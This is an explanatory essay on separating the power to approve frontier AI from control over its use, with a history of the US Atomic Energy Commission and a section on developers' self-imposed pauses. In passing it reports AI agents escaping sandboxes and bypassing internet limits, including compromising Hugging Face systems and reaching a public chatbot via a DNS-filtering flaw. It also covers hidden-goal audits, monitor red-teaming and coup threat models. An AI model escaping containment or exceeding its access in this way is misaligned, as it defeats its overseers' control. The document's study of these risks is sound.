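# Separating the power to approve AI development from control of what it produces, and the lack of a neutral international arbiter

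## What it means to separate approval from control

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability of its time. Approval authority is the power to decide whether a developer may train a stronger one, use it inside the company or offer it to the public. Control of capabilities is the power to use the finished system, to choose who else may use it, or to hold its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Different bodies could hold the two powers, just as a drug regulator approves medicines it neither makes nor sells. With AI, the same body mostly holds both. Developers decide about their own models, and the governments that have begun to review those models also want to use them. Separating the powers is harder between rival countries, because no court or regulator has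 authority over both.

In the United States, for example, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals-intelligence and cyber agency, the job of deciding which models hack well enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. In August, the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a panel, "We want access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reported that the agency was in talks with developers to obtain and deploy them. The order expressly rules out a mandatory licence, so the NSA cannot use it to forbid a release, but the agency has its own uses for the hacking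 ability it assesses.

### Four roles

Separating approval from control means that whoever decides whether an AI system may be trained, used or released does not also hold and use it. Those are two of the four jobs involved in every case of this kind. The third is testing the system to find out what it can do, and the decision may follow the test results or go against them. The fourth is overruling the decision, which somebody may be able to do: a court can strike it down, a legislature can rewrite the law behind it, or a company's board can dismiss the executive who made it.

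Whoever tests an AI system makes part of the decision to approve it. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), a paper on the politics of measuring AI, points out that whoever designs an evaluation chooses which capabilities to measure, how to weight them, how hard to make the test and when to retire it. An approver who accepts a pass mark from someone else also accepts those choices.

The power to decide also differs from halting power, which is the power to stop training, use or release that is planned or under way. A body may have the authority to refuse on paper without being able to stop anyone. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) ask who can stop a system, rather than recommend a stop or request a delay, and they treat the ability to stop one as unproven until someone has used or tested it. By their account, companies build and decide, outside evaluators can look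 and warn, governments can regulate only inside their own borders, and no structure connects them.

### Training, internal deployment and release

Permission to train is decided before the system exists and can be tested, so the approver has to judge from the plan, the amount of computing power and the behaviour of earlier models. A refusal is cleanest at this stage because it leaves nobody with the capability, but it is also based on the least evidence.

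Internal deployment is a developer's or government's use of a model that is unavailable to the public. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that this exclusive access can be temporary or permanent, and that uses can range from personnel and legal work to research. Research use is especially important because a model that helps build its successor shapes what everyone else later receives. Public releases draw scrutiny, and companies often respond to problems once they become visible, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) observes that internal use gives outsiders no such signals. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that far less is known about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on releases, and cites researchers who suspect that internal rules for these decisions may be largely absent.

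Rosenbacke and colleagues describe public release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and the earlier ones may already have made it inevitable. The US order nevertheless ties government access to the period just before a release. The America First Policy Institute has proposed closing this gap by requiring disclosure of any system at or above its developer's state of the art, whatever its stage of development. The earlier stages matter because models can cause harm without any decision to release them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI models in internal testing got around limits on their internet access and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

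### How approval turns into control

A body that sets out only to approve AI development tends to gain control of what that development produces. This happens in five ways, none of which requires the body to be greedy.

Approval starts with testing, which requires access. Most outside evaluators have only sent a model prompts and read its answers. Charnock and colleagues argue that this misses risks that arise inside the developer, and they want evaluators to have roughly an employee's access to systems, staff and documents. Early trials support this. In March 2026 one staff member of METR, an evaluation organisation, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about. When METR and the safety group Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, they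 could not query the model involved, which hampered the investigation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked auditors to find it. Auditors with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model failed.

A conscientious tester therefore asks for more access. But anyone who has the weights can also run the model, and anyone involved in its training can change it. The Foundation concludes that a government agency with enough access to verify that a model has no hidden loyalties could use that access to shape the model's behaviour. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, limiting what they take off the premises and imposing cooling-off periods by contract. Those measures suit a visiting evaluator, but it is harder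 to see who would impose them on an intelligence agency.

Another problem is that few people outside the developers and the security agencies know how to look for dangerous abilities in a frontier model. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, observed in May 2026 that no single US agency has all the expertise needed to review models. By then, the civilian Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which shares responsibility for the tests under the order, had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Even the independent testers are not fully independent, since *The Benchmark Ceiling* reports that most of the bodies behind the leading evaluations have some tie of employment, funding or access to the systems they evaluate. A government looking for a competent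 approver may therefore have to choose between the developers and the security agencies that want to use the models.

A refusal also has to be enforceable. A promise not to run a model is hard to verify, because anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run it. The surest way to stop it from being run is to take custody of the weights or the chips, but whoever holds them can also use them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers a version of this for chips, in which the most advanced ones would be sold first, and perhaps eventually only, to a US-led public-private project among allies. Nobody would have to ban private training runs, because other developers would lack the hardware for the largest ones. The paper predicts better protection against espionage and higher safety standards, but acknowledges that frontier development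 would shrink from perhaps four projects to perhaps one.

Secrecy also does damage, though less visibly. The government has a decent reason to classify its test of hacking ability, since publishing it would help adversaries work out which exploits the government can and cannot detect. But according to Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, the classified test under the US order comes with no unclassified summary for Congress, no role for the Government Accountability Office (Congress's auditor), and no freedom-of-information requests about the criteria or results. Agencies that approve medicines or check vehicle safety use some mixture of published criteria, public comment and records that courts and independent experts can eventually examine. With a classified test, most of the people best placed to show that the approver was wrong work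 for the same government.

Lastly, insiders can still use a model that is banned from public release. The more dangerous an ability is, the stronger the case for withholding it, but also the more valuable it is to those who still have it. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit software flaws. By August the NSA was trying out versions of Mythos, according to *New York Times* reporting that Defense One cites.

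### When the approver has a stake

A hypothetical example, with numbers that are illustrative rather than estimates, shows how a stake in the outcome can affect an approver's decisions. Suppose an approver gives equal weight to each unit of its own gain and each unit of society's gain, and the rest of society does not share its private gain, such as a lead over a rival.

| Case | Choice | Society's result | Approver's private gain | Total as the approver counts it |
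|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Approve | 10 − 12 = −2 | 3 | 1 |
| A | Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Release | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| B | Withhold | 0 | 6 | 6 |

In case A, the model brings society a benefit of 10 and a harm of 12, but the approver also gains 3 privately, so it approves the model even though society loses 2. In case B, releasing the model would give society 4, but the approver gets 6 from keeping the model to itself and only 1 from sharing it, so it withholds the model. Private gain can therefore lead an approver to approve a harmful model or withhold a beneficial one. Critics who look only for lax approvals will miss case B, because withholding looks like caution from outside.

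Let S be what society gains if the project goes ahead rather than not, and P what the approver privately gains. A disinterested approver goes ahead when S is above zero. An approver who gives its own gain a weight of w goes ahead when S + wP is above zero. They disagree only when S and P have opposite signs and wP is larger in magnitude than S. In case A, S is −2 and P is 3, so the approver errs whenever w exceeds two-thirds. In case B, S is 4 and P is 1 − 6 = −5, so it errs whenever w exceeds four-fifths. An approver with a w of 0.9 would therefore get both cases wrong, even though it cares more about society than about itself.

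### Nobody should judge their own case

Lawyers have an old maxim against this arrangement, *nemo iudex in sua causa*, or "nobody should be judge in their own case". Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, finds its classic statement in the emperor Justinian's law code. The leading English precedent, Bonham's Case of 1610, also concerned licensing. A college of physicians claimed the power to fine or imprison people who practised medicine without its licence, and it apparently kept part of the fines. Chief Justice Coke objected that its officers were both judges and parties. Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that even a perfectly fair-minded person should not arbitrate their own dispute, since the other side could then claim the same right. James Madison later extended the idea from judges to legislators who vote for rules that favour their own faction.

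With AI, the damage might go beyond a run of bad decisions. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that exclusive access to advanced AI could let a small group seize power, even in an established democracy. In the past, a would-be ruler has needed soldiers, officials and engineers, and enough of them could refuse to stop the attempt. AI systems that do this work as well as people would remove the need for their consent. If one project were then well ahead of the rest, the few people directing its systems could use them for military planning, weapons design, hacking or persuasion, and nobody outside would have comparable systems to counter them. The argument applies to heads of companies as well as heads of government.

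The risk of a coup depends heavily on how long one actor's lead in AI lasts. Defense One reports that within months of the first Mythos announcement, Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers had released a growing family of models with similar abilities. A lead that short is a poor basis for a coup, but a body that can hold back everyone else's models while it keeps using its own can make its lead last longer.

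### What separation costs

Vermeule tells the history of the maxim to attack it. He calls it a misleading half-truth because public bodies routinely judge their own cases. Legislators draw the districts that elect them. Judges rule on requests that they step aside for bias. Agencies write rules, bring cases under them and decide those cases. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the US Supreme Court allowed a state medical board to investigate doctors, have them charged and rule on the charges, which is close to what Coke had condemned. Vermeule argues that sometimes no impartial body exists, and moving the decision elsewhere only swaps one bias for another. In other cases, he argues, an impartial body could exist, but using it would sacrifice too much expertise, independence or energy.

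Separating approval from control has similar drawbacks in AI. One is delay, because an outside approver needs time to learn what the developer already knows. NHPR reported that President Trump worried the order would hold American companies back in their race with China, and the final text allowed the government 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft.

Expertise is the more serious difficulty, since the people with a stake in a decision also have the most reason to learn about it. In case A, a disinterested approver who knows less might estimate the harm at 9 instead of 12. They would then see a net benefit of 1 and approve, as the biased approver did, so their independence would not benefit society.

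Splitting the roles can also blur responsibility. If one body tests, another decides and a third holds the system, each can blame the others after an accident. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person to be responsible for every consequential decision, so that responsibility is not spread across a committee.

These are good objections to separating everything. They have less force against separating only the final decision from use, because experts with a stake can still run tests and advise a decision-maker who has none. The Administrative Procedure Act already requires a partial split of this kind within American agencies by keeping the staff who investigate and prosecute apart from the staff who adjudicate, although it exempts the agency's heads. Most of Vermeule's examples involve mistakes that others can still correct, as when voters throw out legislators who vote themselves too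 much pay. That may not hold for AI, because sole control of a sufficiently capable system could weaken the institutions that would have to make the correction.

### Courts at home, and nobody between countries

Within a country, someone can usually overrule the approver. According to the Brennan Center, the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026 after the company refused to drop contract limits on certain uses of its models, and a federal judge concluded that this was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power. Legislatures can go further and create an approver who does not answer to the users. The Brennan Center notes that only Congress could establish and fund an independent authority to test advanced models and perhaps license them. The Foundation for American Innovation proposes putting an evaluator in the Government Accountability Office, out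 of the president's reach. Elections also let the public remove officials for bad approvals, provided the public can find out about them.

None of this is fully impartial. Vermeule cites evidence that presidents typically control policy even at "independent" agencies by the end of their first term. But a judge who rules on a dispute over a model does not get to use the model afterwards, which is most of what matters for separating approval from control.

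These institutions don't exist between countries. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet apply the separation of powers to AI in *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) and acknowledge that checks and balances presuppose a structure that can distribute power. The United States and China have no such structure above them. No court can bind both against their will, and no electorate can dismiss both governments. Each government decides whether its own AI systems go ahead and has reason to see the other's calls for restraint as a bid for advantage.

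Filling that gap would require a neutral third party that rival parties trust, that gains nothing from the outcome, and that can test, hold or decide on their behalf. Hobbes held that such an arbitrator must get no greater profit, honour or pleasure from one side's victory than from the other's. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) finds that disclosure and recusal can manage an evaluator's financial conflicts of interest, while political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain. Political conflicts matter most between states, since an international body's staff have nationalities and its budget comes from governments.

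A neutral international arbiter would need experts who could test both sides' systems, and enough access to do so, without passing one side's secrets to the other. If it held model weights or chips, both sides would want assurance that it would not use them, since an international body's power to approve can turn into control as easily as a national body's. It would also need a way to respond if a government refused access. For companies, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes letting evaluators report insufficient evidence as a finding in its own right, so that no company can pass by withholding information. The same rule would make sense for states. The arbiter's decisions would also have to carry some consequence, and it would have no police of its own to enforce them.

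Rivals can sometimes manage without a neutral arbiter. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of 1987, when Washington and Moscow agreed to admit each other's inspectors to their missile sites. Vermeule gives the example of early rounds in local tennis tournaments, where each player calls the balls on her own side of the net and both have a reason to be fair because the other could retaliate. He says this arrangement is fragile because self-serving calls increase near the end of a match, when there is little play left in which to retaliate. A government that expects superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) to settle the contest permanently has the same reason to decide unclear cases in its own favor.

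## The US Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed and promoted the same technology

The United States faced a domestic version of this problem with nuclear energy. In 1946 Congress put the whole field under the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a board of five civilians. The AEC built and stored the country's atomic bombs, and after 1954 it also promoted civilian nuclear power and decided which reactors were safe enough to build. Congress did not separate promotion from licensing until 1974, and it has never given the weapons plants an outside nuclear safety regulator with the power to shut them down.

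### Civilians hold the bombs

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the AEC developed, made and kept atomic weapons. The armed forces, who would have to drop them, could get them only if the president ordered the AEC to hand them over. According to the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a formerly top-secret account, supporters of the law thought that scientists would cooperate more readily with civilians, that civilian control would look better abroad, and that a weapon this powerful belonged with civilians who answered directly to the president. The historian Wellerstein's *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* (2012) adds that they feared a military-run programme would start an unthinking arms race and bypass democracy.

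Under the law, only the president could authorise a nuclear attack, and neither the AEC nor the air force could carry one out alone, because the AEC held the bombs and the air force held the aircraft. Wellerstein notes that officers could not even look at an empty bomb casing without a full FBI background check. In April 1947 President Truman was shocked to learn that he had about 13 bombs, that none had been assembled, and that no competent team was available to assemble them.

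The military wanted custody of the atomic bombs. In a 1948 memorandum, General Kenneth Nichols argued that a single chain of command should run from the president to the combat units and cover their weapons as well as their orders. He warned that if two authorities controlled one function, someone might fail to act out of confusion. The military also argued that crews needed to handle the bombs regularly to trust them. Norris Bradbury, who ran the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, replied that the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to maintain, and that scientists learned how to improve them by inspecting them. The AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal, opposed military custody because he thought the military was far too eager to use the bomb, as Wellerstein finds in his journals.

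In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal argued to Truman that the military should have custody of atomic weapons. Truman refused, citing public policy, the close link between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing system and the state of the world. Forrestal recorded that the president did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop an atomic bomb.

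### How the military got them anyway

Nobody ever formally reversed Truman's decision. Wellerstein describes many small steps that moved more of the arsenal to the military. In June 1950 Truman gave the armed forces 90 bomb assemblies without their nuclear cores, for training. After the Korean War began, he let them keep more of these in Britain, on Guam and aboard aircraft carriers, while the AEC held the cores at home, ready to be flown out. In April 1951 he transferred nine complete bombs to the military. Lilienthal's successor, Gordon Dean, telephoned the White House when he heard of the request, but Truman had already decided.

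President Eisenhower went much further. In 1953 he released enough cores to match the assemblies that the military already held. In 1955 he let the AEC keep custody of the largest bombs at military bases, those above 600 kilotons (about 40 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb), but in 1959 he handed those over too. The Defense Department's history counts complete weapons at the end of each fiscal year:

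| Year | Held by the AEC | Held by the military | Military share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 169 | 0 | 0% |
| 1951 | 429 | 9 | 2% |
| 1953 | 1,152 | 9 | 1% |
| 1954 | 1,463 | 167 | 10% |
| 1955 | 1,499 | 781 | 34% |
| 1957 | 3,578 | 2,250 | 39% |
| 1958 | 3,385 | 4,017 | 54% |
| 1959 | 3,968 | 8,337 | 68% |

In 1961, White House aide Belk sent Bundy, the new president's national security adviser, a summary in which the AEC's share had fallen below 10% (*Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*).

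These figures probably overstate how much the AEC controlled in the early years. At one storage site in 1950, it had eleven employees, while the military had about 500, who did most of the inspection and maintenance. From 1956 the AEC appointed military officers as its own custodians on ships and aircraft, so the officers guarding weapons for a civilian agency took orders from the service that wanted them. A plan that took effect the same year let senior commanders declare a defence emergency, which would transfer all the AEC's finished weapons to the military without a specific decision by the president.

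Wellerstein gives several reasons for the shift. Once the Soviet Union had bombs, a slow handover looked dangerous. Later commissioners also cared less about custody than Lilienthal had. Finally, early bombs had a removable core, which one body could store while another kept the rest, but later ones came sealed. Wellerstein cautions that designers could have kept the removable core if civilian custody had mattered enough to the people instructing them. Similarly, one body could hold an AI model's weights while another held the chips that run it.

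It is hard to say how much civilian custody achieved. The AEC did not keep the arsenal small, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, under either civilian or military custody. Even so, Wellerstein thinks Truman and Lilienthal were right to distrust the military's enthusiasm in the early years, when the United States had little or no retaliation to fear. The president kept the decision to use the bomb after the military took custody, although Eisenhower gave commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in air defence.

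### Promoting reactors and licensing them

The AEC's second conflict of roles began with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which opened nuclear power to private companies. Officials feared that American prestige would suffer if the Soviet Union or Britain got ahead in civilian reactors. Congress therefore told the AEC both to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from it. Walker and Wellock (2010) conclude in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* that these duties, together with the weapons programme, proved incompatible within one agency.

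A company that wanted to build a reactor sent the AEC a safety analysis. The AEC's staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts, reviewed it. The five commissioners then decided whether to grant a construction permit, and the company needed a further licence to start the reactor. The same commissioners also offered companies research, subsidies and seven years' free use of government-owned nuclear fuel. Some members of Congress thought even this was too timid, and in 1956 Congress nearly passed a bill to make the AEC build six reactors itself.

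The AEC wanted these plants built, though it had no financial stake in any of them. One commissioner, Willard Libby, worried in 1955 that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a type that makes more nuclear fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside experts told it privately that they had too little information to be confident that the reactor could run there without endangering the public. In June, with the application still pending, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony on 8 August. Another commissioner, Thomas Murray, disclosed the experts' doubts the next day. The AEC offered the experts' report to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, its overseer in Congress,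 only if the committee would keep it confidential, and refused to give it to the governor of Michigan. On 2 August the commissioners voted three to one to approve the permit.

The AEC had reasons for granting the permit. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that it would not ordinarily do so with such safety questions open, but said that waiting might delay a very important programme. The company had agreed to run tests and would still have to satisfy the AEC before starting the reactor. Labour unions challenged the permit, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1961. Justice William O. Douglas dissented, arguing that it would be hard to refuse the final licence once a company had spent millions on a plant. In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the reactor's coolant and some of its fuel melted, but the plant contained the accident and nobody was hurt. The accident gives some support to both the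 experts' doubts and the AEC's confidence.

The AEC behaved worse over emergency cooling. By the late 1960s utilities were ordering reactors several times larger than any they had run. If one of these lost its cooling water, the melting core might break through the containment building, so public safety depended on backup cooling systems that nobody had tested at close to full scale. The AEC still moved money from safety research, including a planned test reactor, to developing the fast breeder, despite complaints from its own regulatory staff and the outside experts.

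In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho heated a model core nine inches long, let its cooling water escape through a break and injected emergency cooling water. About 90% of the emergency water ran out through the same break without reaching the core. The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from the Joint Committee. At the time, it was asking President Nixon to back the breeder reactor, and utilities were pressing it to issue licences faster. It published interim cooling standards before its task force had finished studying the problem.

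The AEC had a technical defence here too. A real core was 144 inches long, and water flowed through it differently than in the tests. The interim standards were also strict enough to make some plants run at lower power. After 135 days of public hearings, the AEC made only small, though important, changes to them. Its engineers may have been roughly right about the cooling, but the AEC had given people good reason to doubt them by hiding the test results.

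When critics asked the AEC to stop reactors from discharging hot water into rivers, it replied that it had no legal authority over the matter. The courts agreed, but the AEC opposed bills to grant it that authority unless they applied the same rules to coal plants, because it feared putting nuclear power at a disadvantage. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, that the AEC's "crabbed interpretation" of its duty to consider environmental harm made a mockery of the law.

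In Walker and Wellock's account, the AEC cared about safety as much as growth but treated growth as more urgent. It also had a fair case against some of its critics. Two scientists at an AEC-funded laboratory calculated that its radiation limits could cause 17,000 extra cancers a year, but most specialists thought they had greatly exaggerated the danger. The AEC still proposed cutting permitted releases about a hundredfold. Both historians worked for the agency that replaced the AEC as regulator, which might incline them against it, but they report its reasoning at length.

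The outside experts in the Detroit case had much less of a stake than the commissioners, but this made no difference because the experts could only advise. Their independence would have mattered more if they had made the decision and the AEC had advised them.

### The split of 1974

Soon after the Detroit permit, Congress considered creating separate agencies for licensing and promotion. The Joint Committee's staff advised against it, mainly because an agency that only regulated would struggle to recruit qualified people. In 1957 Congress settled for making the advisory committee permanent, publishing its reports on licence applications and requiring a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC disliked all three changes but accepted them because Senator Clinton Anderson had attached them to a bill it badly wanted, which would provide up to $500 million of government accident insurance.

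By 1971 the AEC was trying to reform itself. Its new chairman, James Schlesinger, told an industry meeting not to expect the AEC to fight the industry's political battles, and described the agency as "a referee serving the public interest". He won over some environmentalists, but the old disputes went on. After the 1973 oil crisis, the Nixon administration had a separate reason to break up the AEC, because it wanted one agency to run research on every kind of energy.

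President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act, which split the AEC into two agencies, on 11 October 1974. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) dates the start of both to 19 January 1975. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing, inspection and safety rules for civilian reactors. It also got its own research office, so the people developing reactors could no longer take money from the safety budget. The law gave the NRC's five commissioners fixed terms and let the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Energy Research and Development Administration took the rest of the AEC, including reactor development, the national laboratories and nuclear weapons, and became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

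The separation of regulation from promotion did not extend to the weapons complex. The Department of Energy owned the plants that made plutonium and bomb parts, set their production goals and judged for itself whether they were safe. *U.S. Federal Oversight of Nuclear Reactors by NRC, DOE, and DoD* (Ponangi and Lutz, 2025) explains that any "person" who wants to run a reactor needs an NRC licence. The legal definition of "person" excludes the Department of Energy for most purposes.

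Congress addressed part of this in 1988, after safety problems emerged at several ageing weapons plants. It created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose five members can inspect the plants, investigate accidents and publish recommendations. The energy secretary must respond publicly but may reject the advice. The board therefore has evaluation access but no approval authority or halting power. In 2018 the Department of Energy issued an order restricting what the board could see, and Congress responded the following year by writing stronger access rights into law.

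### The executive orders of May 2025

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed orders meant to speed up nuclear construction. In Executive Order 14300 he complained that the NRC charged applicants by the hour while it took years to decide, and that it guarded against remote risks without considering the harm of having fewer reactors. He told the NRC to rewrite its regulations and to rule on applications for new reactors within 18 months. A companion order directed the Department of Energy to approve at least three privately developed test reactors outside its national laboratories, and another told the Army to get a reactor running at a military base in the United States by September 2028. Neither the test reactors nor the Army's reactor would need an NRC licence.

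Executive Order 14300 connects the two routes by requiring the NRC to create a fast track for designs that the Department of Energy or Defense has tested and shown to work safely. NRC reviewers may consider only risks that come from the new use, not those the other department has already addressed. A company could take a design through a department that wants reactors built, then bring it to the NRC with much of the safety case already settled.

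The White House also increased its control over the NRC. A February 2025 order had already required independent agencies to submit their major regulations for White House review. In June Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a commissioner and former chairman, who said he had been fired illegally and without cause. According to *The transformation of the NRC* in Nuclear News, the agency's membership, mandate and relationship with the president changed more in 2025 than in any comparable period in four decades. When government funding lapsed that October, the NRC suspended normal operations but continued its essential safety duties and its work on Executive Order 14300. It has since regained a full set of commissioners and has been issuing new rules.

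Supporters of the orders argue that the Departments of Energy and Defense have run their own reactors for decades and can competently judge a small test reactor. They also see no point in having a second agency repeat the first one's work. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, argues that the orders make a serious accident more likely by compromising the NRC's independence and letting developers bypass it. His organisation had criticised the AEC over emergency cooling in 1971.

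The orders again combine promotion and approval for the first reactors of a new design, when the regulator knows least and has most to learn from a sceptical review. The instruction to approve at least three test reactors is especially hard to reconcile with an open-minded assessment, because the president set the number before the department had examined the designs. The orders do not recreate the AEC, because the NRC still licenses commercial power plants and owns no reactors, and Congress has not repealed the 1974 law.

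### What made the split possible, and what it cost

Congress could split the AEC because Congress had created it. Congress was not neutral, since its Joint Committee often wanted reactors faster than the AEC did. But the committee's members resented having information withheld from them, and in 1957 that was enough to get the safety reports published. From then on, every reactor application produced a report and a hearing that opponents could use. The bomb plants had no such public licensing, which is probably one reason they kept regulating themselves.

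In 1957 too few people were qualified to staff a separate regulator, but by 1974 the AEC had spent two decades training a regulatory staff that the NRC could take over. Governments that want an independent body to approve frontier AI are closer to the situation in 1957.

The drawbacks of separation are harder to measure. Executive Order 14300 contrasts the 133 completed reactors that the United States authorised between 1954 and 1978 with the two authorised since then that have entered commercial operation. Separation explains only some of that difference. Many of the 133 got their operating licences from the NRC, after the split. Utilities stopped ordering reactors in the 1970s largely because electricity demand grew more slowly and borrowing became expensive, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island discouraged them further. Licensing had also slowed before the split. According to Walker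 and Wellock, the average construction permit took about a year in 1965 and more than 18 months by 1970, as the AEC's caseload grew by about 600% and its regulatory staff by only 50%.

A better argument against the NRC is that a regulator with no stake in a technology's success can still be biased against it. People blame a nuclear regulator for an accident but rarely for a reactor that nobody built, so it has reason to refuse or delay even when the benefits outweigh the risks. Congress tried to correct for this in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that its licensing would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear power. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026), a history of attempts to reform the NRC published by the Energy Innovation Reform Project, also favours targeted reforms. Such reforms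 give the regulator a reason to care about delay while leaving someone else to promote reactors.

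## AI developers that decide when to slow themselves down

AI developers have a conflict of roles like the one Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission, but theirs arose by default. Unless a law requires otherwise, the company that trains a model decides whether it is safe enough to use or sell, and keeps the model either way. In autumn 2026 the heads of several leading developers publicly endorsed a slower pace. OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed parts of their own work, and each decided how long its slowdown would last.

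### How a company approves its own model

Most large developers start from a written safety policy that lists the abilities the company is worried about, such as hacking or helping someone make a biological weapon. The company sets a threshold for each ability and promises certain safeguards before it goes further with a model that crosses one. Staff then test the model, sometimes with outside help, and executives decide whether to proceed. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, a group of employees advises, the chief executive or someone he appoints decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish such policies and follow them, but each developer still sets its own thresholds.

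OpenAI slowed down its Astra model and then launched it, all within about five weeks. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in the model and was slowing it down (Constantin, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed the rating. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had launched the model by 11 September. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) reports that demand was so heavy that the company stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

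OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged the test results, set the safeguards and approved the release. It also announced that its own product had crossed its most serious threshold, which a company interested only in sales would probably not have disclosed.

A board can overrule its executives, but doing so is harder than its formal powers suggest. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. The dispute was not about approving a particular model, but it showed that formal authority may give a board little real power when employees and investors side with the executive. Courts mostly act after someone has been harmed. The US government can intervene, as it did in 2026 with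 an order that took two Anthropic models offline, but no US law requires a developer to ask permission first.

### Amodei's call for a slower pace

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had long argued that a careful company could do more good by competing than by staying out. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, he argued that care was no longer enough and that developers had to improve their models more slowly (Amodei, 2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by the Hugging Face incident, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of AI agents could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

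Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. By 2026, he argued, researchers had plenty to study, and an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. He did not propose to halt training. His plan had three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this alone and asked governments to require it of others.
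2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The newsletter writer Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all supported Amodei within hours. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, disagreed. Altman had already told his staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with competitors, though Siddiqui reported that agreement might be hard to reach.

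Their support committed them to very little. On 29 November, eleven weeks later, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

### What the pauses stopped

OpenAI first paused before the essay came out. In August, Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra as the reasons for concern.

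On 20 September another agent escaped while working on a search task. It reached a public chatbot by exploiting a weakness in the filtering of DNS requests, the lookups that turn website names into addresses. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, says that an alarm went off within 15 minutes and reached human reviewers three minutes later. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its newest models, as well as any use of them with tools. It also abandoned the training run involved, although that run already penalised escapes of this kind, and planned a new one with more work on alignment (getting a model to do what its makers intend). ChatGPT and the company's other public services kept running as normal.

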